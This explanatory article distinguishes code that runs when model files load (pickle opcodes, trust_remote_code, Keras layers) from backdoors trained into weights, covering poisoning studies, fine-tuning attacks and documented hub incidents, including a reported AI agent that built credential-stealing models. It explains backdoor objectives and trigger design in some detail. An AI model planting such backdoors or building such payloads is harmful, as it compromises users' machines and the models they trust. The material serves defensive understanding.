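# Malicious code in model files and backdoors in model weights: two supply-chain risks often given one name

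## What a downloaded model contains

Malicious code in model files and backdoors in model weights are two ways a machine-learning model from a stranger can harm its user. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an email, into an output, such as a judgement of whether the email is spam. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the function gave good answers on example data. Training a large model takes a lot of data, computing power and expertise, so many developers start from weights that someone else has trained. They download these weights as files, much as they would a software library, and take on a similar risk because someone else decided what went into the files.

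### Publisher, hub and user

Model hubs are public sites where anyone can upload and download models. The best known is Hugging Face. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy the site for about $12.9 billion, and said it had more than 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies. The site held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. It had grown to 3,273,389 public model repositories by 26 November, when Düzgün (2026) scanned them all for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

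Hugging Face's documentation describes a repository as a version-controlled folder, which means the site keeps a history of every change to the files. The folder usually includes a model card, a page describing the model's intended uses and limitations. PyTorch Hub, by contrast, hosts no models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hub fetches a repository from the code-sharing site GitHub and runs the loading code in it, with no automated security scan.

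Three parties handle a model before it is used. The publisher trains a model or modifies someone else's, then uploads the files. The hub stores the files, and some hubs also scan them. The user picks a repository, downloads it and runs the model, often inside a product whose customers supply the inputs. Siddiq and colleagues describe the trust between these parties as mostly implicit. Users rely on download counts and the hub's default settings, while the hub expects publishers to follow safe practice and publishers expect the hub to do the checking.

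The name on a repository does not reliably identify who made its files. An attacker can download a good model, change one file and upload the result as an improved version. Someone who steals a maintainer's login can put altered files in the original repository, where users may trust them because of the model's reputation. An attacker who controls a mirror site, or the copy cached on the user's disk, can replace files after they leave the hub, without changing the repository.

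### The parts of a repository

A downloaded model is a folder of files with different purposes. When judging the risk, it is most useful to know whether each part is data that a program only reads or instructions that a program carries out.

| Part | Where it usually sits | Data or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One or more large files, in formats such as safetensors, pickle or GGUF | Data, though some formats wrap the numbers in instructions |
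| Architecture: the operations that combine the weights with an input | A library on the user's computer, or Python files in the repository | Instructions |
| Loading code | The same library, or Python files in the repository | Instructions |
| Configuration | `config.json` | Data, though it can select which code runs |
| Tokenizer: the rules for cutting text into pieces and numbering them | `tokenizer.json` and related files, sometimes a Python file | Usually data |
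| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, `tokenizer_config.json`, or inside a GGUF file | Instructions in a small template language |

People use the word "model" for several of these things at once. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, distinguishes the architecture, which it calls the skeleton, from the checkpoint, which is the set of weights for a given architecture. The user installs the library separately, and it already contains the code for common architectures, so a repository for one of these needs only the weights, the tokenizer and a configuration file that records details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) points out that the configuration does not fully define the computation, and that the labels on the stored arrays of numbers are only conventions until code interprets them.

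Some repositories ship code because their models use new architectures. A researcher who invents a new way for a language model to keep track of word order has to distribute the Python that implements it along with the weights, or every user would have to write it again. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including that of DeepSeek-R1, a widely copied Chinese reasoning model. They counted repositories by tags and file names, so the figure includes some whose code a user may never need, and it does not measure how popular each repository is. To load such a model through Transformers, the user sets an option named `trust_remote_code` to true, after which the publisher's Python runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on that machine. Hugging Face advises users who do this to name an exact version of the repository,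 so that the publisher cannot later change the code they run.

A configuration file can cause code to run even though it contains no program. A field in it called `auto_map` can point to Python files elsewhere in the repository, and if the user has set the trust option, those files run before the library reads any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that used this method. Digregorio and colleagues found another case in Keras, a library for building neural networks. They could replace the name of a network layer in the configuration with the name of a Python function that starts other programs, and Keras would call that function while loading the model. Keras fixed this in version 3.9. The researchers conclude that a text format such as JSON guarantees little by itself, because the danger depends on what the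 program reading the text does with it.

Weights files vary in the same way. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's general serialization format. A pickle file consists of instructions that can call functions when Python reads it. Safetensors files store only named arrays of numbers and a description of them, and Transformers loads that format when the repository offers it. This keeps code out of the weights file, but Digregorio and colleagues note that the user still needs architecture code, which may come from an unverified source.

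GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, is harder to classify. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) lists it with safetensors among the weight-only formats. Düzgün describes a GGUF file as a header and a table of metadata, followed by a list of the arrays and then the weights. By this account, "weight-only" isn't quite accurate, because the metadata include a chat template, which is a small program.

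The chat template is a program, usually written in a template language called Jinja2, that turns a conversation into text the model can continue. A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has no built-in notion of a conversation. The template therefore writes out the list of messages as one text, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that descend from the same base model but use different markers, and warns that the wrong ones make performance drastically worse. So a publisher has good reason to supply the template along with the weights. Fogel (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, stresses that the template runs every time someone uses the model, between the user's words and the text that reaches the weights. Its powers are limited,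 though it can still add words to the conversation. In the C++ programs that commonly run GGUF files, according to Düzgün, the template engine has no Python behind it, and the usual tricks for reaching the operating system from a template fail.

### Loading and inference

Loading turns the stored files into a working model in the computer's memory. According to Ali and Case, a program reads the file, rebuilds the model's structure, restores the numbers and returns a model ready for use. In its basic mode, Transformers creates a model of the right shape with random weights, reads the trained weights from disk, and replaces the random weights with the trained ones. The user sees almost none of this. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that a single command downloads the configuration, vocabulary and weights if they are not already on the disk, and then loads them. On some settings,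 using that command amounts to running a program, though the user may think of it as opening a document.

Inference happens after loading, each time the model answers an input. With a chat model, the template assembles the conversation, the tokenizer converts the text into numbers, and the architecture's operations combine those numbers with the weights to produce a reply. The program loads the model once, when it starts, but may then run inference millions of times, on inputs from people who have never heard of the repository.

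A backdoor in a model's weights can do damage only during inference, because weights have no effect until an input arrives. Malicious code can act during loading or inference, so the timing of harm is only a clue to its cause. Because some payloads wait until the model runs, Ali and Case built a detector that loads a model, feeds it a made-up input of a suitable kind and monitors what the computer does throughout. The detector also records the phase in which each action takes place, since the same sequence of requests to the operating system can be benign during loading and suspicious during inference.

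### A spam filter with four numbers

A very small model makes the parts easier to keep apart. Suppose a spam filter looks for three things in an email: the word "free", the word "winner", and "cf", a rare token that ordinary mail hardly ever contains. Each input is 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it does not. Training has given the three inputs the weights 2, 1.5 and 0, and has also produced a bias of −1, a constant that the filter adds to every score:

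score = 2 × free + 1.5 × winner + 0 × cf − 1

A score above zero means spam. An email that reads "free winner" scores 2 + 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 2.5, so the filter marks it as spam. An email with none of the three words scores −1 and gets through. Because "cf" has a weight of 0, adding it to an email doesn't change the score, so "free winner cf" also scores 2.5.

In a repository for this filter, the weights file would hold four numbers, including the bias. The architecture would be the rule "multiply, add, compare with zero", the configuration would record that there are three inputs, and the tokenizer would be the ordered list of words. There would be no chat template because the filter isn't a chat model. Loading would read the four numbers into memory and attach them to the rule, and inference would compute a score for each incoming email.

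### Two harms

A downloaded model file can contain code that the user never asked to run, or weights that make the model answer wrongly when its input contains a particular trigger.

In the first case, the filter may work correctly. An attacker could store the correct four numbers in a file that also contains a command to steal passwords, and "free winner" would still score 2.5 on a computer that the attacker now controls. Digregorio and colleagues say that this kind of attack targets the host system, not the functioning of the model. In the second case, the computer multiplies and adds exactly as the architecture specifies, but the filter gives the wrong verdict whenever a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears in the email.

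Microsoft makes the same distinction in its work on detecting backdoors in language models. It treats tampering with code as malware, a well-understood risk for which malware scanning and ordinary software security are the first line of defence. It reserves "model poisoning" for hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights. Other writers use the word more loosely. Siddiq and colleagues describe a hijacked account spreading "poisoned models", but they mean models with Python code that runs on loading, and the weights may be unchanged. A user who hears that a hub has checked a model for poisoning, or found it safe, therefore cannot tell from those words alone which of the two harms the hub looked for.

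## Code that runs when a model file is loaded

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use the pickle format. Pickle files can call functions by design, so an attacker only has to choose the function and doesn't need a bug in Python.

### How Python reads a pickle file

The instructions in a pickle file are called opcodes, and Python carries out each one as it reads it. Python keeps the values it is working with on a stack, adding and removing them at the top. Some opcodes push a number or a piece of text onto the stack. Others take several values off and replace them with a list or a dictionary. When Python reaches the opcode STOP, it returns the value on top of the stack, which should be the finished model.

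Most opcodes do nothing more than this. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) singles out three groups that matter for security. Import opcodes such as GLOBAL use a module name and an object name to find a Python function or class on the user's computer, then push it onto the stack. Invocation opcodes such as REDUCE take a function and its arguments off the stack, call the function and push the result. Alteration opcodes such as SETITEM change an existing object, which may belong to the running program rather than to the model. An import followed by a call is enough to run nearly any function that Python can find, including a standard one that executes operating-system commands.

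Pickle needs this ability because it has to save almost any Python object, including objects whose classes were written long after pickle. A list of values often isn't enough to rebuild such an object. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose `Tensor` objects (arrays of numbers) read their numbers from a separate file. The library's author gives the class a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. In this example, the function reads weights, and its argument is the name of the file to read. Pickle writes both into the saved model. On loading, Python imports the function, calls it with the file name and puts the rebuilt tensor on the stack.

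The documentation for Python's *pickle* contrasts the format with JSON, which can hold numbers, text, lists and dictionaries but cannot record that two parts of an object refer to the same data. A network whose first and last layers share a set of weights, if saved as JSON, would load with two separate copies. However, loading JSON from a stranger does not in itself allow the stranger to run code.

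An attacker writes a class whose `__reduce__` method returns a harmful function. Python loads the resulting file the same way as a harmless one, because the opcodes record which function to call but not the purpose of the call.

### The spam filter with one extra call

A pickle can be very short and still call a function. *Security of Python’s pickle and marshal modules* takes apart one that consists of six opcodes and lists the contents of a folder. The same technique works harmlessly on the spam filter, whose weights file holds the numbers 2, 1.5, 0 and −1. Suppose someone saves these numbers with an extra call to `print`, the Python function that displays a line of text. Leaving out the header, which gives the version of the format, Python would work through the file like this:

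| Opcode | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins print` | Imports the function `print` | `print` |
| BINUNICODE "Hello from the filter" | Pushes the text | `print`, text |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | `print`, (text) |
| REDUCE | Calls `print`, so the line appears on the screen, and pushes the result, an empty value | empty value |
| POP | Throws the empty value away | nothing |
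| EMPTY_LIST | Pushes an empty list | [ ] |
| MARK, then BINFLOAT four times | Marks a position and pushes the four numbers | [ ], mark, 2, 1.5, 0, −1 |
| APPENDS | Moves everything above the mark into the list | [2, 1.5, 0, −1] |
| STOP | Returns the list | nothing |

The first five rows were added. Without them, the file would begin at EMPTY_LIST and return the same list. Python prints the greeting before it reads any weights, then clears the stack and continues loading the file normally.

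The filter scores each email the same with either file. The user's only clue is the line on the screen, and an attacker would use a function that displays nothing.

### Properties of the attack

Python calls the function under the account of the person who loaded the model, so the function can do whatever that account is allowed to do. It might read saved passwords on a laptop, or the keys to the company's databases on a server that runs models for customers.

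Loading the file is enough to trigger the attack. The attacker doesn't need to influence the emails that later reach the filter, and those emails don't need to contain a particular word. A user who loads a model to test it runs the code before the test begins.

The test would not reveal much anyway, since the weights can be the same ones an honest publisher trained. An attacker can copy the weights from a respected model without any training data or knowledge of machine learning. Users also have less reason to inspect the file when the model works well.

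The harmful code disappears if someone copies the numbers into a clean file. Typing 2, 1.5, 0 and −1 into a new file leaves the call to `print` behind, because the call was never part of the numbers. A behaviour learned into the weights would survive the same copying, which makes this a useful test of which harm a file contains. (Code that alters the weights as it runs is an awkward exception.)

Converting a pickle file to safetensors can itself run malicious code, because the usual way to get the numbers out of a pickle file is to load it. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated that a malicious PyTorch model could compromise the service that converted models to safetensors on Hugging Face, as DeepLearning.AI's *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reported. Conversion is therefore safer on an isolated machine or with a loader that restricts what the file can call. Kellas and colleagues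 note that many repositories keep a pickle version next to the safetensors one to support older software, so a user can still load the pickle file after conversion.

### Code outside the pickle format

A repository can also include Python files that run when the user enables `trust_remote_code`. Anyone can read these files before loading the model, which is harder to do with opcodes in a weights file. PyTorch Hub has a similar option, `trust_repo`.

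Custom code is rare on Hugging Face, the largest hub, but becoming more common. Siddiq and colleagues found that the number of new repositories there with such code rose from double digits a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba released new model families and users rushed to publish variants. On PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models, every repository relies on custom code, though the two have only 42 repositories between them. None of the five hubs in the study ran custom code in a comprehensive sandbox, an environment that cuts a program off from the rest of the computer.

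Most of this code appears to be harmless. Siddiq and colleagues searched it for known malware signatures and found no clear evidence of malware. The matches were mainly with file formats and checks for virtual machines. Their reading of some 600 developer discussions is more worrying, because a warning does little good if developers don't realize that code will run. Many thought the trust option only allowed the library to read a model's metadata, and others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the repository.

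Attackers have exploited this. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes a repository under the name "facebook-llama", chosen to imitate Meta's official account. Its three Python files looked like the usual configuration, architecture and tokenizer code, but each contacted an outside web address when someone used the model. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* reported a copy of an OpenAI release whose `loader.py` script downloaded and ran a program that steals information from Windows computers. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, a figure HiddenLayer thought the attackers had probably inflated. Victims ran this script themselves, so no setting in a model library could have protected them.

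Keras lets a developer add a small piece of Python to a model as a "Lambda layer", for example to rescale an image's brightness before the next layer processes it. Digregorio and colleagues explain that Keras may save this code as bytecode, the compiled form of a Python program, which can execute when someone loads the model. Keras now has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks such layers from loading. The researchers found several flaws in safe mode that let a model run code anyway. The Keras developers fixed them, the last in version 3.11.3.

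The risk also depends on the program that opens the file. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports that Transformers loads only the weights of a TensorFlow model and takes the architecture from its own code. A malicious Lambda layer has no effect in Transformers, but its code runs when a user opens the same file with the regular Keras loading function.

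TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can save a model in a format called SavedModel, which stores the whole computation as a graph. Each point in the graph is an operation that takes in arrays and passes its result to the next. Most operations are arithmetic, but some read and write files. Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues showing that a model can use TensorFlow's functions to reach files and the network during inference. The harm occurs when the model runs, after it has loaded normally, but it still comes from an instruction in the file rather than a learned number. TensorFlow's developers describe the format as insecure for models from untrusted sources.

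Researchers disagree about how risky ONNX is, a format that also stores a graph and that many programs can read. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists it with pickle among methods that let an attacker inject code into a file. Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely, because an ONNX graph uses a limited set of predefined operators. Kellas and colleagues say that some operations in ONNX and SavedModel can be abused in particular settings, but that nobody has observed a real attack through either. The last two views seem better founded than the list, which doesn't distinguish ONNX's fixed set of operators from pickle's ability to import any Python function.

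### Formats and loaders that keep code out

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. For the spam filter, a safetensors file would contain the four numbers, a name for the array, its shape and the type of number. The format has no opcode for calling a function, so there is nowhere to put the call to `print`. A program that reads the file does little more than copy the numbers into memory. Kellas and colleagues report that independent auditors have examined the format and that it is considered secure.

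A safetensors file stores only weights, so the architecture and everything else that pickle could rebuild must come from elsewhere. A repository can therefore have a clean safetensors file and still require `trust_remote_code`. Digregorio and colleagues say that such weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem".

Some developers need the parts of a model that code-free formats leave out. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can save a model as JSON with no executable code. But the JSON file omits some training settings, so the library's documentation recommends pickle to people who need to keep them, for example when several computers train a model together.

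PyTorch's developers chose to restrict pickle loading, which keeps many existing files usable. Their weights-only loader follows the same opcodes as ordinary pickle but imports only functions and classes on a short list, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors. It arrived in PyTorch 1.13 and became the default in version 2.6. A loader of this kind would stop with an error on the doctored spam filter at the first row of the table, because `print` is not on the list. It would load the ordinary version normally.

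The list also blocks legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered their models only as pickle, and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the weights-only loader would reject. Users had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The rejected models needed 36 functions and classes that were not on the list, many of them from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. PyTorch lets users add to the list, but they have to work out for themselves which additions are safe.

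Some library developers avoid these errors by switching the protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its loading function because its models need functions that are not on the list. One Flair model, which finds names of people and places in English text, had more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues read the model's operations and the library's source code and concluded that the model was harmless. Few users would make these checks, and most would not know that the library had switched the protection off.

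PickleBall, developed by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to find which classes and functions a harmless model could need, then blocks everything else during loading. In their tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones (79.8%), while adding about 2.6% to the running time. PyTorch's fixed list loaded 22% fewer harmless models. But PickleBall still rejected about one harmless model in five, including 36 of the 51 from YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, according to Qin and colleagues. An attacker could also try to do damage by combining functions that the list allows.

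Skops, a format for models from the scikit-learn library, lists the object types in a file that are not trusted by default and will not load them until the user approves. The protection therefore depends on how well the user judges which types are safe.

### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file. Users downloaded these repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month. Most of those downloads were of repositories that also offered safetensors, but repositories with pickle alone accounted for over 400 million. The repositories with pickle alone included 29 of the 100 most downloaded on the site.

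Qin and colleagues found a much lower figure for newer models. Of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files. Their publishers included Nvidia, IBM and OpenAI, and the most popular file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The two studies counted different repositories and used different methods, so their figures don't show a fall from 45% to 9% in a little over a year. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of every age and relied on file extensions. Qin and colleagues counted only recent repositories and also checked the contents of many of the doubtful files. The most likely explanation for the gap is that publishers of new models have largely moved to safer formats while many people still use old models. Neither figure measures how often people load pickle files, since Transformers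 picks the safetensors version when a repository has both.

### Three documented cases

JFrog, a software security company, scans new models on Hugging Face several times a day. In early 2024 it announced that it had found about 100 with malicious functions, as Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024) reported on 28 February. The "backdoor" in that title means hidden access to a computer, not a behaviour learned by the model.

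The model JFrog described in most detail came from a new user called baller423. Its author had used `__reduce__` to put a program into a PyTorch file, with one version for Windows and another for other systems. The program opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. JFrog ran the payload on an isolated computer full of fake passwords to see what the attacker would do. The connection lasted a day, but the attacker sent no commands.

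There are good reasons to doubt that criminals were behind it. The address at the other end belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page for a near-identical model that appeared soon afterwards told people not to download it. JFrog wrote that most of the "malicious" payloads on the site were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that code would run, for instance by opening the calculator. It later told reporters that 10 of the roughly 100 models were "truly malicious", according to TNN Support's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. But some users complained that another model from the second account had harmed them, and Hugging Face blocked it.

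A smaller case followed in early 2025, when the security company ReversingLabs found two repositories containing PyTorch files that opened a reverse shell to a fixed address. It reported them to Hugging Face on 20 January, and the site removed them within 24 hours. Neither imitated a popular model, which an attacker looking for victims would normally do. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reported that Karlo Zanki, who analysed the files, thought they looked more like a trial of a new technique than an active attack. ReversingLabs did not name any victims.

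Attackers can also distribute a malicious model without a model hub. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* describes two packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, whose names imitated Alibaba's cloud service. Each contained a PyTorch model that, when loaded, ran hidden code that collected information about the computer and sent it to the attacker.

Few of the millions of models on Hugging Face are known to be malicious. JFrog's report for 2026 put the number it had detected at 495, according to BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks*. Automation could raise that number quickly, as a campaign in November 2026 suggests. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's investigation, the company concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the campaign's models. The agent was a version of ARTEX, a system for carrying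 out attacks, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

On 24 November the agent published what appeared to be a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2, but the repository held no real weights. Its Python files and two pickle files contained the same program for stealing credentials, so loading the model through either kind of file could run it. The program collected passwords and access keys from the computer's settings and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. It first ran fourteen seconds after publication, on the agent's own machine, and published the agent's OpenAI key and database password.

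Five hours later the same account uploaded a second repository, under the name of a Mistral model. It contained no weights, so it could not have held a learned backdoor. Its code relied on `trust_remote_code` and searched for the folders and database settings of a server that runs models for other people. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the attacker had obtained data from a real victim. PyTorch's default settings since version 2.6 would have blocked the pickle files, and the Python files could run only for someone who had turned on `trust_remote_code`.

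## Backdoors learned into the weights

An attacker can also do harm without putting any code in the file. A learned backdoor is a behaviour stored in a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack on a user who lacks the computing power to train a neural network and gets one from somebody else. The user tests the network on private examples and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target. A backdoored network therefore has to be nearly as accurate as one without a backdoor on clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger. It also has to give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present, and the attack success rate measures how often it does.

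One backdoored network classified American road signs. It misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

Triggers can be much harder to see than a sticker. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Their backdoored model disclosed its confidential instructions once the input met a length condition. In another test, an ordinary conversation set off a malicious action when it grew long enough, though the attacker had added nothing to it.

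### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. An attacker can use the same procedure with some extra examples. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's objective as a sum of two losses. In slightly simpler notation, the attacker looks for the weights θ that minimize

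L(θ) = average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over clean examples + λ × average of ℓ(f(x′; θ), y′) over triggered examples

Here f(x; θ) is the model's output on input x, and ℓ is the loss on one example. In the clean part, y is the correct answer, so a low loss means the model works normally. In the triggered part, x′ is an input that contains the trigger, and y′ is the answer the attacker wants, regardless of the correct one.

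The number λ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to ordinary accuracy. If λ is zero, the formula describes honest training. If λ is very large, the clean examples hardly count, and the model may start giving the attacker's answer to every input. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) instead multiplies the clean loss by 1 − α and the triggered loss by α, which is equivalent when λ = α / (1 − α).

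The clean examples keep the backdoor hidden by training the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, and the formula has no separate term for secrecy.

### The spam filter with one changed weight

The spam filter from earlier needs only one change. Its weight on the rare token "cf" was 0, and an attacker sets it to −6:

score = 2 × free + 1.5 × winner − 6 × cf − 1

The email "free winner" still scores 2.5, so the filter marks it as spam. The email "free winner cf" now scores 2 + 1.5 − 6 − 1 = −3.5 and passes as legitimate. A spammer who knows about the backdoor can get emails like this through by adding "cf".

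| Email | Score with the honest weight (0) | Score with the backdoored weight (−6) |
|---|---|---|
| free | 1 | 1 |
| winner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| free winner | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| free cf | 1 | −5 |
| winner cf | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| free winner cf | 2.5 | −3.5 |

The attack success rate on spam rises from 0 to 100%. Both filters give exactly the same scores on a test set without "cf", so a larger test set without it would not help tell them apart.

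Training would produce this weight without anyone setting it by hand. A common loss for a filter of this type is ln(1 + e^(−score)) when the desired answer is "spam" and ln(1 + e^(score)) when it is "legitimate". As an example, let λ be 1 and use one clean example, "free winner" with the answer "spam", and one triggered example, "free winner cf" with the answer "legitimate". With the weight at 0, the total loss is 0.08 + 2.58 = 2.66. With the weight at −6, it is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. The clean example's loss is the same in both cases, so the clean data does not keep the weight at 0.

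### From four weights to billions

Anyone who reads the filter's four numbers can see a suspicious −6 next to a meaningless token. Reading a deep network's weights gives no such clue, because the input passes through many layers of arithmetic, the weights are unlabeled, and each weight helps process many different inputs. Training on triggered examples shifts many weights slightly, and the backdoor results from the combined effect of these shifts. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first. But the user usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to fit this detector into the existing network's weights.

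An attacker may need to change only a tiny fraction of a model's weights. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes an attack that changed as little as 0.0003% of them. In a model with three billion weights, that would be about 9,000 numbers, none of which would mean much by itself.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that backdoors with different triggers and effects partly relied on the same few features, which are recurring patterns across many values in a model's internal activity. Suppressing one feature completely disabled a backdoor that made a model refuse harmless requests. But the researchers found these features by comparing each backdoored model with its clean original.

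An attacker can put a backdoor in a model's weights by poisoning the data that someone else trains it on, fine-tuning the model and publishing it, or editing the weights directly.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning the training data requires the least access. Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an attacker can post documents there and wait for someone to collect them. The developer who later publishes the model may know nothing about the backdoor. In that case, checking that a repository belongs to a reputable publisher gives no protection.

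Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the larger models were trained on far more clean data. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, tried other amounts of clean data for the two smaller sizes, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

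Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to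 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and of little use to most attackers. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

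Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to write a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

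The most effective poison tested was ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, stating that the trigger and the command go together. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The largest model wrote the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts with such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model wrote the command on only 10.5% of prompts. Models trained without the poison never wrote it. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%.

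Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so the success rate for a single run could be much lower than 92.7%. They also used a large dose of roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They did not try smaller doses with the file paths, which worked much better than the rare string. The results from Souly and colleagues therefore don't show that 250 documents are enough for any behaviour. Both studies do support the view that larger models are not safer, since Souly and colleagues needed no more documents for larger models and Hu and colleagues had more success with them.

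### Malicious fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. An attacker can fine-tune a good model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples and publish the result. This costs far less than pretraining and gives the attacker full control over the data. But many users then fine-tune the model again, which may damage the backdoor.

Training on clean mail would not damage the backdoor in the spam filter. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the input for "cf" is 0 in every ordinary email. The weight would stay at −6 however long the training continued, unless the procedure also routinely shrinks all weights. In a deep network, the weights that produce the backdoor also process ordinary inputs, so training on clean data changes them.

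Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out when this harms the backdoor. "cf" was one of their triggers. They chose rare tokens because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and fine-tuning would probably overwrite it. After one step of the user's fine-tuning, the loss on triggered examples changes by approximately

−η × (gradient of the backdoor loss · gradient of the user's loss)

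where η is the size of the step. A gradient lists how quickly the loss would rise with each weight, and the dot means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up. If the sum is negative, the user's training works against the backdoor, and the backdoor loss goes up. Kurita and colleagues added a penalty for this conflict to the attacker's objective. They also replaced the model's internal representation of each trigger with an average of those for words that already suggested the attacker's answer.

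The researchers tested the method on Google's language model BERT, assuming that the attacker had the user's fine-tuning data. On film reviews, the trigger made the model classify every negative review as positive. Accuracy on clean reviews was 92.3%, against 92.9% for a model without the backdoor. Spam filters were harder to backdoor without detection. A simpler attack got 97.1% of spam emails through, but the filter's score on clean mail fell from 99.0 to 41.0, which any user would have noticed. The refined attack kept that score at 98.8 but got only 57.8% of spam through. The researchers suspect that spam emails contain such strong signs of spam that a trigger cannot easily outweigh them.

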